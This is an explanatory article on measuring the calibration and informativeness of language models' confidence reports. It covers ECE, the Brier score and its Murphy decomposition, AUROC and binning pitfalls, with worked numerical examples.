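# Calibration without informativeness in AI confidence reports

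## AI confidence reports and the meaning of calibration

A confidence report is a number or phrase, such as "80% sure" or "fairly confident", that an AI system uses to state how likely an answer or claim is to be right. The usual standard for judging these reports is calibration. A system is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other number it uses. The standard comes from statistics and weather forecasting. AI researchers now apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

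Two systems can be equally well calibrated and still differ greatly in how useful their confidence reports are. Suppose each answers the same 100 questions and gets 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence in every answer. The second reports 90% confidence in fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% in the other fifty, of which 25 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a person with time to check only fifty answers could catch 25 of the second system's 30 mistakes by checking the 50% group. The first system's reports wouldn't help them choose which answers to check.

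Developers seldom publish even the calibration score. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They present the review as an illustration, not a full survey.

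### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. There are four common ways to get a confidence number from such a model.

The simplest way to get a confidence report from a model is to ask for one. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each, and prompted models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a statement such as "61%" or "medium". They set the training target for each answer to GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. They concede that this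 target can be wrong for an individual problem. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low target because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications. Stated confidence, which much of the literature calls "verbalized", is available for any model that writes text, and it is the only kind most users see.

Token probabilities are the second source. For a multiple-choice question, one can rescale the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D so that they sum to one. For a free-text answer, one can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, usually with a correction for length. However, Lin and colleagues explain that this product measures uncertainty about wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them, so each can look doubtful even when the model has no real alternative answer. A common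 way around this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the word "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the result P(True), and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses a version of it for short trivia answers.

A third method is to ask the same question many times, with random word choice switched on, and count how often the model's answers agree. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and took the frequency of the most common answer. They matched answers by spelling, which would count "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute uncertainty over meanings instead of spellings.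 *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) also compares meanings, for five commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A language model sorts 50 answers into groups with the same meaning, and the share of the largest group becomes the confidence, so a largest group of 40 gives a confidence of 0.8.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor guide when a question has several right answers. A model that knows the primes may well give a different one each time it is asked to name a prime below 208. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that measured confidence fell and accuracy rose as the number of valid answers increased from one to six. Measures based on token probabilities showed the same pattern.

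The last source is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The simplest design in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of the text and takes a weighted sum of the result, with the weights adjusted so that the sum predicts whether the model's forecast came true. What a probe measures depends on what it was trained to predict. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) describes a probe trained to predict whether ten answers to the same question would differ in meaning more than was typical for that model and set of questions. A favorable reading from that probe means that the model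 will probably give much the same answer each time, but that answer could still be wrong.

Token probabilities, agreement and probes all estimate a model's internal confidence, as opposed to the confidence it states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating confidence signals as interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which signal was scored.

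### Which event the number is about

A confidence report such as "70%" is also incomplete without the event it refers to. It might be the probability that this particular answer is right, that the model would get this question right, or that some claim is true, whoever made it.

Kadavath and colleagues gave the first two separate names. P(True) concerns a specific proposed answer. P(IK), for "I know", concerns the question before any answer exists, and should match the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, develop the same distinction as response calibration and capability calibration. Suppose a model gets a certain question right in six tries out of ten, and the answer shown is one of the correct ones. The ideal confidence is 1 for that answer and 0.6 for the model's ability to handle the question.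 A user reading a single answer needs the first number, while an operator deciding how many attempts to pay for needs the second, which is the use Yang and colleagues have in mind.

Rating a claim supplied from outside differs from rating the model's own answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, mostly asked eleven models to pick an answer and rate it, but for one test they supplied 2,000 question-and-answer pairs, half of them deliberately false. The models only had to say how likely each supplied answer was to be correct, so the share of correct answers did not depend on their skill at finding them. A report of 10% on a supplied claim amounts to 90% confidence that the claim is false, which can be very useful to know, whereas 10% on the model's own answer mostly gives the user a reason to disregard it.

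### Calibration and its usual score

Write C for the reported confidence and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c that it reports,

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c.

Confidence reports are calibrated if, for every confidence level c, the event happens in a share c of the cases where the report was c. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct. The condition applies to a collection of reports, so a single report of 80% on an answer that turns out wrong is not by itself evidence of bad calibration, because one in five such answers should be wrong.

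Normally nobody knows the true probability for a single case, only its outcome. Michael and colleagues devised a test that avoids this problem. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within, say, five years. American life tables give the correct probability for each guess, so the researchers can check every report directly.

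For ordinary questions the usual tool is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the reports into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins b. Here n(b) is the number of answers in a bin, N the total number, acc(b) the share of answers in the bin that are right and conf(b) the average confidence there. Take an invented system that answers 100 questions and uses four levels of confidence:

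| Reported confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07. On average, this system's numbers are seven percentage points away from the facts.

ECE measures the size of the gaps but not their direction. The system is too confident in the top two rows and not confident enough in the bottom two. To capture direction, Michael and colleagues use a separate measure, overconfidence, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy. Here it is 0.74 − 0.70, or 0.04, because the gaps in the bottom two rows partly cancel those in the top two.

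The choice of bins also affects the ECE. If all 100 answers went into a single bin, the ECE would drop from 0.07 to 0.04 without any change in the system. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus an eleventh for reports of exactly 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice. Differences in binning alone may make ECE figures from two papers incomparable.

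### The Brier score and AUROC

A more basic limitation of ECE is that it can be zero even when right and wrong answers get the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens when confidence is always equal to overall accuracy. Researchers therefore report other measures alongside ECE, most often the Brier score and AUROC.

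The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome y, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A report of 0.9 receives a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a report of 0.5 receives 0.25 either way. The four-level system in the table scores 0.189. A system that is also right 70 times in 100 but always reports 0.7 scores 0.21, which is worse, even though its ECE is perfect. The two measures give different results because the Brier score combines calibration with how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. It can be split exactly into parts that measure each.

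The Brier score also depends on which event the report is scored against. If a model gets a question right six times in ten, a report of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24 against single answers and zero against the model's success rate. Yang and colleagues prove that the difference is always the variance of the model's correctness, which no confidence report can remove.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability of a confidence report to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, and perfect separation is 1. In the table above, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer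 has the higher confidence in 1,215 of them and ties in 510, so the AUROC is (1,215 + 255) / 2,100 = 0.70.

Only the order of the reports counts. If the four-level system halved all its numbers, its AUROC would stay at 0.70 and its calibration would be ruined. Here are the three invented systems side by side, each with 70 right answers out of 100:

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
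| Always reports 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Reports 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |
| Four levels, as in the table above | 0.07 | 0.189 | 0.70 |

Judged by ECE alone, the third system comes last. Most people would rather have it than the first.

### Three questions about a confidence report

All three measures compare reports with outcomes, which is only one way to judge a forecast. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness: consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment; quality, the match between forecasts and observations; and value, the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. Each has a counterpart for AI systems.

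Calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed frequencies, is one aspect of forecast quality. *Forecast verification*, a website by meteorologists that sets out Murphy's scheme, lists nine attributes of quality, including calibration, which meteorologists call reliability.

A confidence report can also be judged by whether it matches what the forecaster believes. This is clear enough for a human, but for a language model the practical test is whether stated confidence agrees with internal confidence, which researchers call faithfulness. Calibration does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose the perfectly calibrated system that always reports 70% has token probabilities near 0.9 on half of its answers and near 0.5 on the rest. Its reports leave out a distinction that its own computations contain.

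Another question is whether the confidence number helps anyone. *Forecast verification* gives an example of a forecast that is accurate but useless, which is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A forecast can also be useful despite its errors. A weather model may predict scattered thunderstorms in a region but put every one of them in the wrong place. Most standard measures would rate that forecast as poor, but it would still help a forecaster who has to warn the public that afternoon.

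## How the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A poor Brier score can have several causes. The system's percentages may be wrong, or they may be right on average but too similar to one another to separate right answers from wrong ones. Or the outcomes may just be hard to call. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, gave a formula that puts a number on each of these:

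Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty term

The calibration term measures how far the reported probabilities are from how often the event happened in the cases that got each report. Resolution measures how much that frequency differs between groups of cases that got different reports. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happened, so the reports don't affect it. For a system answering questions, the base rate is the share of its answers that are right. A low Brier score is good, so a system does well by having a small calibration term and a large resolution.

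### Deriving the identity

All cases with the same report form one group. For each group, p is the report, o is the share of its cases in which the event happened, and w is the group's share of all cases. As before, y is the outcome of a single case, 1 or 0.

The error on a single case is p − y. Adding and subtracting o splits it in two:

p − y = (p − o) + (o − y)

Here p − o is the error in the number the whole group received, and o − y is the distance between this one case and its group's average. Squaring gives

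(p − y)² = (p − o)² + 2(p − o)(o − y) + (o − y)²

When we average over the group, the cross term in the middle drops out, because 2(p − o) is the same for every case and the values of o − y add up to zero, since o is the average of the y's. For example, in a group of 50 answers with 45 right, o is 0.9. The 45 right answers contribute −0.1 each to the sum of o − y, or −4.5 in total, and the five wrong answers contribute +0.9 each, or +4.5 in total.

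The last term averages to o(1 − o), the variance of the outcomes within the group. To see this, note that a share o of the cases has a squared distance of (1 − o)² and a share 1 − o has a squared distance of o², and that o(1 − o)² + (1 − o)o² = o(1 − o). Weighting each group by w and summing over the groups gives the two-term form:

Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² + Σ w·o(1 − o)

The first sum is the calibration term. The second, called refinement, is the variance left within the groups. It is low when the answers in each group are almost all right or almost all wrong. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this two-term version to Sanders, who published it in 1963, ten years before Murphy's paper.

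Murphy's version splits refinement further, by the same trick. Let m be the base rate, and write the distance of an outcome from it as y − m = (y − o) + (o − m). Square this and average over all cases. The cross term vanishes again, since y − o adds up to zero in every group, and what remains is

m(1 − m) = Σ w·o(1 − o) + Σ w(o − m)²

On the left is the variance of all the outcomes, which is the uncertainty term. On the right are refinement and resolution. So refinement equals uncertainty minus resolution (statisticians know this as the law of total variance), and putting that into the two-term form gives Murphy's identity:

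Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² − Σ w(o − m)² + m(1 − m)

The names of these terms vary between fields. Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", although a high value means that the forecasts are unreliable. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, prefer "miscalibration". According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the current terms in machine learning are "calibration loss" and "refinement loss", and refinement has also been called "sharpness" and "resolution". The name "resolution" is confusing here because refinement is a penalty, so lower is better, while higher is better for resolution in Murphy's sense.

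Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a shorter derivation of the same result that also makes the terms easier to interpret. It compares three sets of reports on the same cases: the ones the forecaster issued, a recalibrated set that replaces each report with its group's observed frequency, and a constant set that repeats the base rate. The calibration term is the Brier score of the issued reports minus that of the recalibrated ones, which is how much correcting the numbers would improve the score. Resolution is the constant set's score minus the recalibrated set's, which is how much better the corrected numbers would score than the base rate. The uncertainty term is the constant set's score. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that resolution is also the variance of the recalibrated reports. It is therefore zero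 exactly when those reports are all the same.

### Three reporters and 100 answers

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 60 of them are right. Three reporters rate these same answers:

- The constant reporter says 60% every time.
- The sorting reporter says 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right.
- The overconfident sorter divides the answers into the same two groups but says 100% and 40%.

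The uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every reporter. The constant reporter has a single group whose report, observed frequency and base rate are all 0.6, so its other two terms are zero. The sorting reporter's numbers match the observed frequencies, so its calibration term is also zero. Those frequencies (0.9 and 0.3) are each 0.3 away from the base rate, which gives a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09. The overconfident sorter has the same groups and therefore the same resolution, but each of its numbers is 0.1 too high, so its calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01.

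| Reporter | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (60%) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sorting (90% or 30%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident sorter (100% or 40%) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Computing the score directly gives the same figures. The sorting reporter has 45 squared errors of 0.01, 5 of 0.81, 15 of 0.49 and 35 of 0.09. They add up to 15, or 0.15 per answer.

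The overconfident sorter is worse calibrated than the constant reporter and still has a much better Brier score. ECE would rank them the other way round, at 0.10 against zero. The Brier ranking seems the more sensible one here. Anyone who learns that the overconfident sorter overstates by ten points can subtract ten and recover the sorting reporter's numbers exactly, whereas nothing one could learn about the constant reporter's habits would help to tell its answers apart. (What that information is worth to a user depends on what mistakes cost, which the Brier score leaves out.)

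Reports score better than always giving the base rate only if their resolution exceeds their calibration term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) uses this as the test of a useful forecast and includes an invented forecaster who narrowly fails it. The true probability of the event is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55, and the forecaster reports it correctly except when it is 0.55, when the report is 100%. Five sixths of the forecasts are perfect, but the resolution is 0.029 and the calibration term is 0.034, so the forecaster would score better by reporting the base rate of 30% every time.

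Merkle and Hartman analyzed four forecasting systems that answered 76 questions in a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The system with the highest resolution also had the worst Brier score. Compared with the best-scoring system, it was 0.010 better on resolution but 0.049 worse on the calibration term.

### Why recalibration cannot create resolution

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, divide forecasting into two jobs: sorting the cases into bins and choosing a number, called a label, for each bin. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones sorts the days perfectly but labels them badly, giving a refinement of 0 and a calibration term of 1/16. A forecaster who says 50% every day has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement of 1/4.

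In the identity, the label p appears only in the calibration term. If a reporter changes a group's label from 100% to 90%, or even to 12%, the group still contains the same cases with the same outcomes, so w, o, m and resolution stay the same. Relabelling can at most reduce the calibration term to zero, which leaves a Brier score equal to refinement. That minimum is 0.15 for the overconfident sorter and 0.24 for the constant reporter, which has only one group.

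This limits what recalibration can do for a language model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about two standard methods for correcting the percentages that models state. Temperature scaling adjusts all the reports with a single fitted parameter, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function from reports to observed frequencies. Neither method makes the reports better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. To gain resolution, a system has to give different numbers to cases that previously got the same number, which requires more information about those cases.

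However, relabelling lowers resolution if it gives the same label to two groups with different frequencies, because they become one group. The overconfident sorter could become perfectly calibrated by saying 60% for both of its groups, but its resolution would fall by 0.09. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved the general rule that a report computed from another report, for example by rounding every percentage to the nearest ten, has at most the resolution of the original.

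Resolution also ignores direction. A backwards reporter could make the same two groups as the sorting reporter but swap the labels, reporting 30% where 90% of the answers are right and 90% where 30% are. Its resolution would still be 0.09, but its calibration term would be 0.6² = 0.36, its Brier score a poor 0.51, and its AUROC 0.19 instead of 0.81. So high resolution means that the reports would be informative to someone who knew how to read them, but higher numbers may still go with worse answers.

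In practice, however, the correct labels are known only afterwards. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can nearly match them as the cases come in, by replacing each report with the average outcome of the earlier cases that got the same report. The resulting Brier score exceeds the refinement of the original reports by at most k(ln t + 1)/t, where t is the number of cases and k the number of different reports. With two different reports, this bound is about 0.002 after 10,000 cases, but 0.11 after 100, which is more than the sorting reporter's resolution. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, so the typical loss should be smaller.

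### Other scoring rules

The Brier score is one of many strictly proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best only if the reporter states the probability it believes. They all split in the same way. DeGroot and Fienberg derived a version of this result for yes-or-no events in the early 1980s, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine.

Bröcker's construction takes two quantities from whichever score is in use. The entropy e(q) is the expected score for reporting q when q is the true probability. The divergence d(p, q) is the extra penalty one should expect for reporting p when the truth is q. Then, in the notation used above,

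expected score = e(m) − Σ w·d(m, o) + Σ w·d(p, o)

and the three parts are uncertainty, resolution and the calibration term. For the Brier score, e(q) is q(1 − q) and d(p, q) is (p − q)², which gives back Murphy's formula. The logarithmic score charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what actually happened. Its entropy is the one used in information theory.

The choice of score can change which reporter ranks higher. On the logarithmic score (using natural logarithms), the constant reporter gets 0.673 and the sorting reporter 0.468, the same order as before. The overconfident sorter gets an infinitely bad score because it said 100% for five answers that were wrong. The infinite penalty is entirely in the calibration term. If it had said 99% instead, it would get 0.551 and be ahead of the constant reporter again.

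The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank two reporters differently even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right. Reporter A says 80% for half of the answers and 20% for the other half. Reporter B says 100% for fifteen answers, 0% for another fifteen and 50% for the remaining seventy. If all these percentages match the observed frequencies, A has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.175) and B has the better logarithmic score (0.485 against 0.500). B's certainty about thirty answers counts for more than A's partial knowledge of all 100 under the logarithmic score, but for less under the Brier score.

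Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a general version of this asymmetry for proper scores that have a maximum penalty, which excludes the logarithmic score. If a forecaster's calibration term goes to zero under the Brier score, it goes to zero under all the others. The same does not hold for refinement, which they show by constructing two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts. But if reporter B's numbers can be computed from reporter A's, as with rounding, then by Bröcker's result A has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score.

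### Reports grouped into bins

Murphy's identity is exact only if all the reports in a group are identical. This condition is easy to meet when a model states only round percentages. But token probabilities and probe outputs can take almost any value, so researchers usually bin them, as they do for ECE, and use each bin's average report as p. The three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

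Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that to get the exact Brier score from the three terms, one has to add the variance of the reports within the bins and subtract twice the covariance between reports and outcomes within the bins. In an extreme case, all 100 of the sorting reporter's answers go into a single bin. The average report and the observed frequency are both 0.6, so the calibration term and resolution are both zero and the three terms add up to 0.24. The true Brier score is 0.15. The within-bin variance is 0.09 and twice the covariance is 0.18, and 0.24 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0.15.

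Stephenson and colleagues saw the same thing in 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperatures in the Pacific. Their Brier score was 0.19, but with all the forecasts in one bin, the three terms added up to about 0.25.

With ten bins the mismatch is usually small, though it may not be negligible. Xi and colleagues split the Brier scores of two language models this way and put the mismatch for stated confidence at 0.003 to 0.006, but some of their figures differ by more. For Qwen3-14B on the NQ-open question set, the terms add up to 0.433 and the Brier score is 0.416.

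Researchers disagree about where the leftover belongs. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution, arguing that simple recalibration cannot easily remove it. Siegert's method of comparing scores puts it in the calibration term. Two papers could therefore give different resolutions for the same confidence reports without either having made a mistake.

Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. If every report is different and each gets its own bin, every bin contains one case and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Foster and Hart point out that refinement is then zero. Resolution therefore equals the uncertainty term and the calibration term equals the whole Brier score, whatever the reports were, so the split is formally correct but useless.

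*Calibration in Context* (2026) uses isotonic regression to avoid having to choose bins. The method sorts the cases by report and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the report rises, until no such falls remain. Because the method assumes that higher reports should go with higher frequencies, it would merge the backwards reporter's two groups into one, giving a resolution of zero and a calibration term of 0.27. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this way of estimating the terms to a 2021 paper by Dimitriadis and colleagues.

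The calibration term also depends on the recalibration method. Siegert analyzed 27 years of forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before. The calibration term was 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a smooth fitted curve.

### Small samples

An observed frequency is only an estimate of the true success rate. A group of 50 answers with a true success rate of 90% will often contain 43 or 47 right answers instead of 45, and the calibration term counts that chance difference as miscalibration. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard formulas overestimate the calibration term, underestimate the uncertainty term, and can be wrong in either direction about resolution. They also proved that no unbiased set of formulas exists, so their own formulas only reduce the bias.

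The correction to the calibration term subtracts an estimate of what chance alone would contribute. In the 100-answer example this is 0.003, so the overconfident sorter's calibration term falls from 0.010 to 0.007. The sorting reporter's falls from zero to −0.003, although an average of squares can't be negative. This happens because exactly 45 and exactly 15 right answers match the reported confidences more closely than even a perfectly calibrated reporter's results usually would.

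Chance adds more to the calibration term as the number of groups grows. If a perfectly calibrated reporter spread the 100 answers over twenty groups of five, with about the same variance within each group, its calibration term would average around 0.03. That is three times the figure for the overconfident sorter, whose numbers really were wrong. Comparing a model that uses three confidence levels with one that uses twenty therefore makes the second look worse calibrated relative to the first than it is, unless the sample is large.

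Random variation in the estimates can be a bigger problem than their bias. In a 2013 paper, Siegert simulated the forecaster who says 100% when the true probability is 55%, using 100 runs of 250 forecasts each. The standard formulas overestimated both the calibration term and resolution by about 0.003 on average. But the calibration term also varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.012, and the bias correction did not reduce that variation.

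Researchers often compute error bars by resampling, which means drawing cases at random from their data many times and recomputing the score each time. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) warns that resampling adds noise, and that this noise can only increase the calibration term because the differences in that term are squared. An interval slightly above zero is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

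A related bias affects predictions of what recalibration would achieve. The refinement computed from a sample is the score the reports would have had with the best possible labels for that sample, chosen in hindsight. Those labels will score somewhat worse on new cases. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* concludes that the sample refinement is too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach.

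### Comparing different sets of questions

The uncertainty term is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and it shrinks as the share of right answers approaches 0 or 1. Resolution cannot exceed this term. Brier scores from different question sets are therefore hard to compare, and comparing their individual terms is not much easier.

Results from Xi and colleagues show how misleading the comparison can be. They trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right and tested it on several question sets. Qwen3-14B got 73% of its answers right on TriviaQA and under 7% on a version of SimpleQA.

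| Question set | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| SimpleQA | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

The probe was nearly useless on SimpleQA, even though its Brier score there was slightly better than on TriviaQA. Always predicting the base rate would have scored 0.061 on SimpleQA, which beats the probe, while on TriviaQA the probe did far better than the base rate. Dividing resolution by the uncertainty term makes this difference clear, giving 59% for TriviaQA and 7% for SimpleQA.

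The safest way to compare two models is to test them on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores language models' forecasts on prediction-market questions, averages the per-question difference in squared error over the questions both models answered. This removes most of the effect of question difficulty, but it compares whole Brier scores rather than their separate terms.

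Merkle and Hartman raise the deeper difficulty that the base rate of a mixed set of forecasting questions may depend on how someone happened to word them. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight of them happen. The base rate is 0.8, resolution is zero and the Brier score is 0.16. Now suppose five of the questions instead ask whether the event will fail to happen, and four of those five events happened. The forecaster now gives 80% to five questions, four of which have the answer yes, and 20% to the other five, one of which has the answer yes. The Brier score is still 0.16, but the base rate has fallen to 0.5, the uncertainty term has risen from 0.16 to 0.25, and resolution has risen from zero to 0.09, although the forecaster knows nothing more than before.

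Their remedy is to reorder the answer options of each question at random many times and average the resulting terms. This treats all forecasters alike but produces an artificial base rate, which for yes-or-no questions tends toward 0.5 regardless of the actual outcomes. This problem mostly doesn't arise for reports about a system's own answers, because "right" has the same meaning for every question.

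The three terms still depend on which answers are pooled. Suppose the 100 answers in the earlier example were 50 about history, with 45 right, and 50 about chemistry, with 15 right. A system that gives 90% confidence for every history answer and 30% for every chemistry answer has the same scores as the sorting reporter, including a resolution of 0.09. But its confidence never varies within a subject, so its resolution there is zero, and someone who asks only about chemistry will see 30% every time.

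## Why a system that only reports base rates is perfectly calibrated

A system that gives 90% to every history answer and 30% to every chemistry answer can be perfectly calibrated without any information about individual answers. So can a system that gives one number to everything. The argument is short:

1. Calibration compares each reported number with the share of right answers among the cases that got that number.
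2. A system that always reports the base rate has only one number to check, and that number matches.
3. A report that never varies cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

So a system can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence reports don't discriminate at all between correct and incorrect answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) similarly distinguishes knowing how often a model is wrong from knowing which of its answers are wrong.

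The constant reporter does need to know the base rate, but that is cheap to learn. Four hundred graded answers will usually pin it down to within five percentage points. (On a small test, a constant report can even get a better calibration score than truthful reports that vary.)

### Two forecasters and alternating rain

Foster and Hart illustrate the problem in *Calibeating* with an example in which it rains every other day, starting on day 1. Forecaster F1 gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. Forecaster F2 gives a 50% chance every day.

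| Forecaster | Calibration term | Refinement | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

(F2's calibration term is exactly zero only after an even number of days. After an odd number t, there has been one more wet day than dry, and the term is 1/(4t²), which is already down to 0.002 by day 11.)

Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, because a forecaster needs to know something about the weather to get a low refinement score. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days. After a dry day and then a wet one, there is a 90% chance of more rain, and after two wet days there is a 90% chance that the rain stops. A forecaster who notices this pattern can put the two situations in separate groups, each with a variance of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

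If the weather were a fair coin toss each day, no such knowledge would exist. Every forecaster's refinement would be close to 0.25 in the long run, and F2's forecast would be the best possible. Zero resolution therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is ignorant, because the outcomes may be unpredictable.

In a sense, F1 also reports only base rates, one for odd days and one for even days. Every perfectly calibrated forecaster does this, because calibration means that the number reported for each group of cases is that group's base rate. Calibrated forecasters differ in how they sort cases into groups, and the constant reporter puts every case in the same group.

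### Topic base rates that look like skill

Sorting by topic can produce impressive scores. The history and chemistry reports, for example, have a pooled resolution of 0.09, and their AUROC is high too. With 45 of 50 history answers and 15 of 50 chemistry answers right, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer:

- In 1,575 pairs, the right answer is about history and the wrong one about chemistry, so the right answer has the higher confidence.
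- In 75 pairs it is the other way round.
- In 750 pairs, both answers are about the same topic and their confidence is tied.

The AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. All of the apparent skill comes from pairs that cross topics, because the AUROC within either topic is 0.5.

The same thing can happen with individual questions instead of topics. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are right and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one response is right and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

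One study tested five open-weight models on mathematics and science questions, using four measures of certainty based on token probabilities. Every measure was better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at telling right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at telling right from wrong responses. Such a score could help an operator decide which questions to send to a human expert, but would be nearly useless for choosing the best of ten candidate answers.

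Meteorologists ran into this problem much earlier. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined an ocean planet with two small islands, one warmer than the other, where no forecast can improve on stating the local climate. The event to forecast was a maximum temperature above zero. In their simulation, each forecast came from 100 random draws from the local climate, independent of that day's weather, so the forecasts should have had no skill. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the two islands, both the Brier score's improvement over the base rate and the AUROC rose as the difference between the islands' climates grew.

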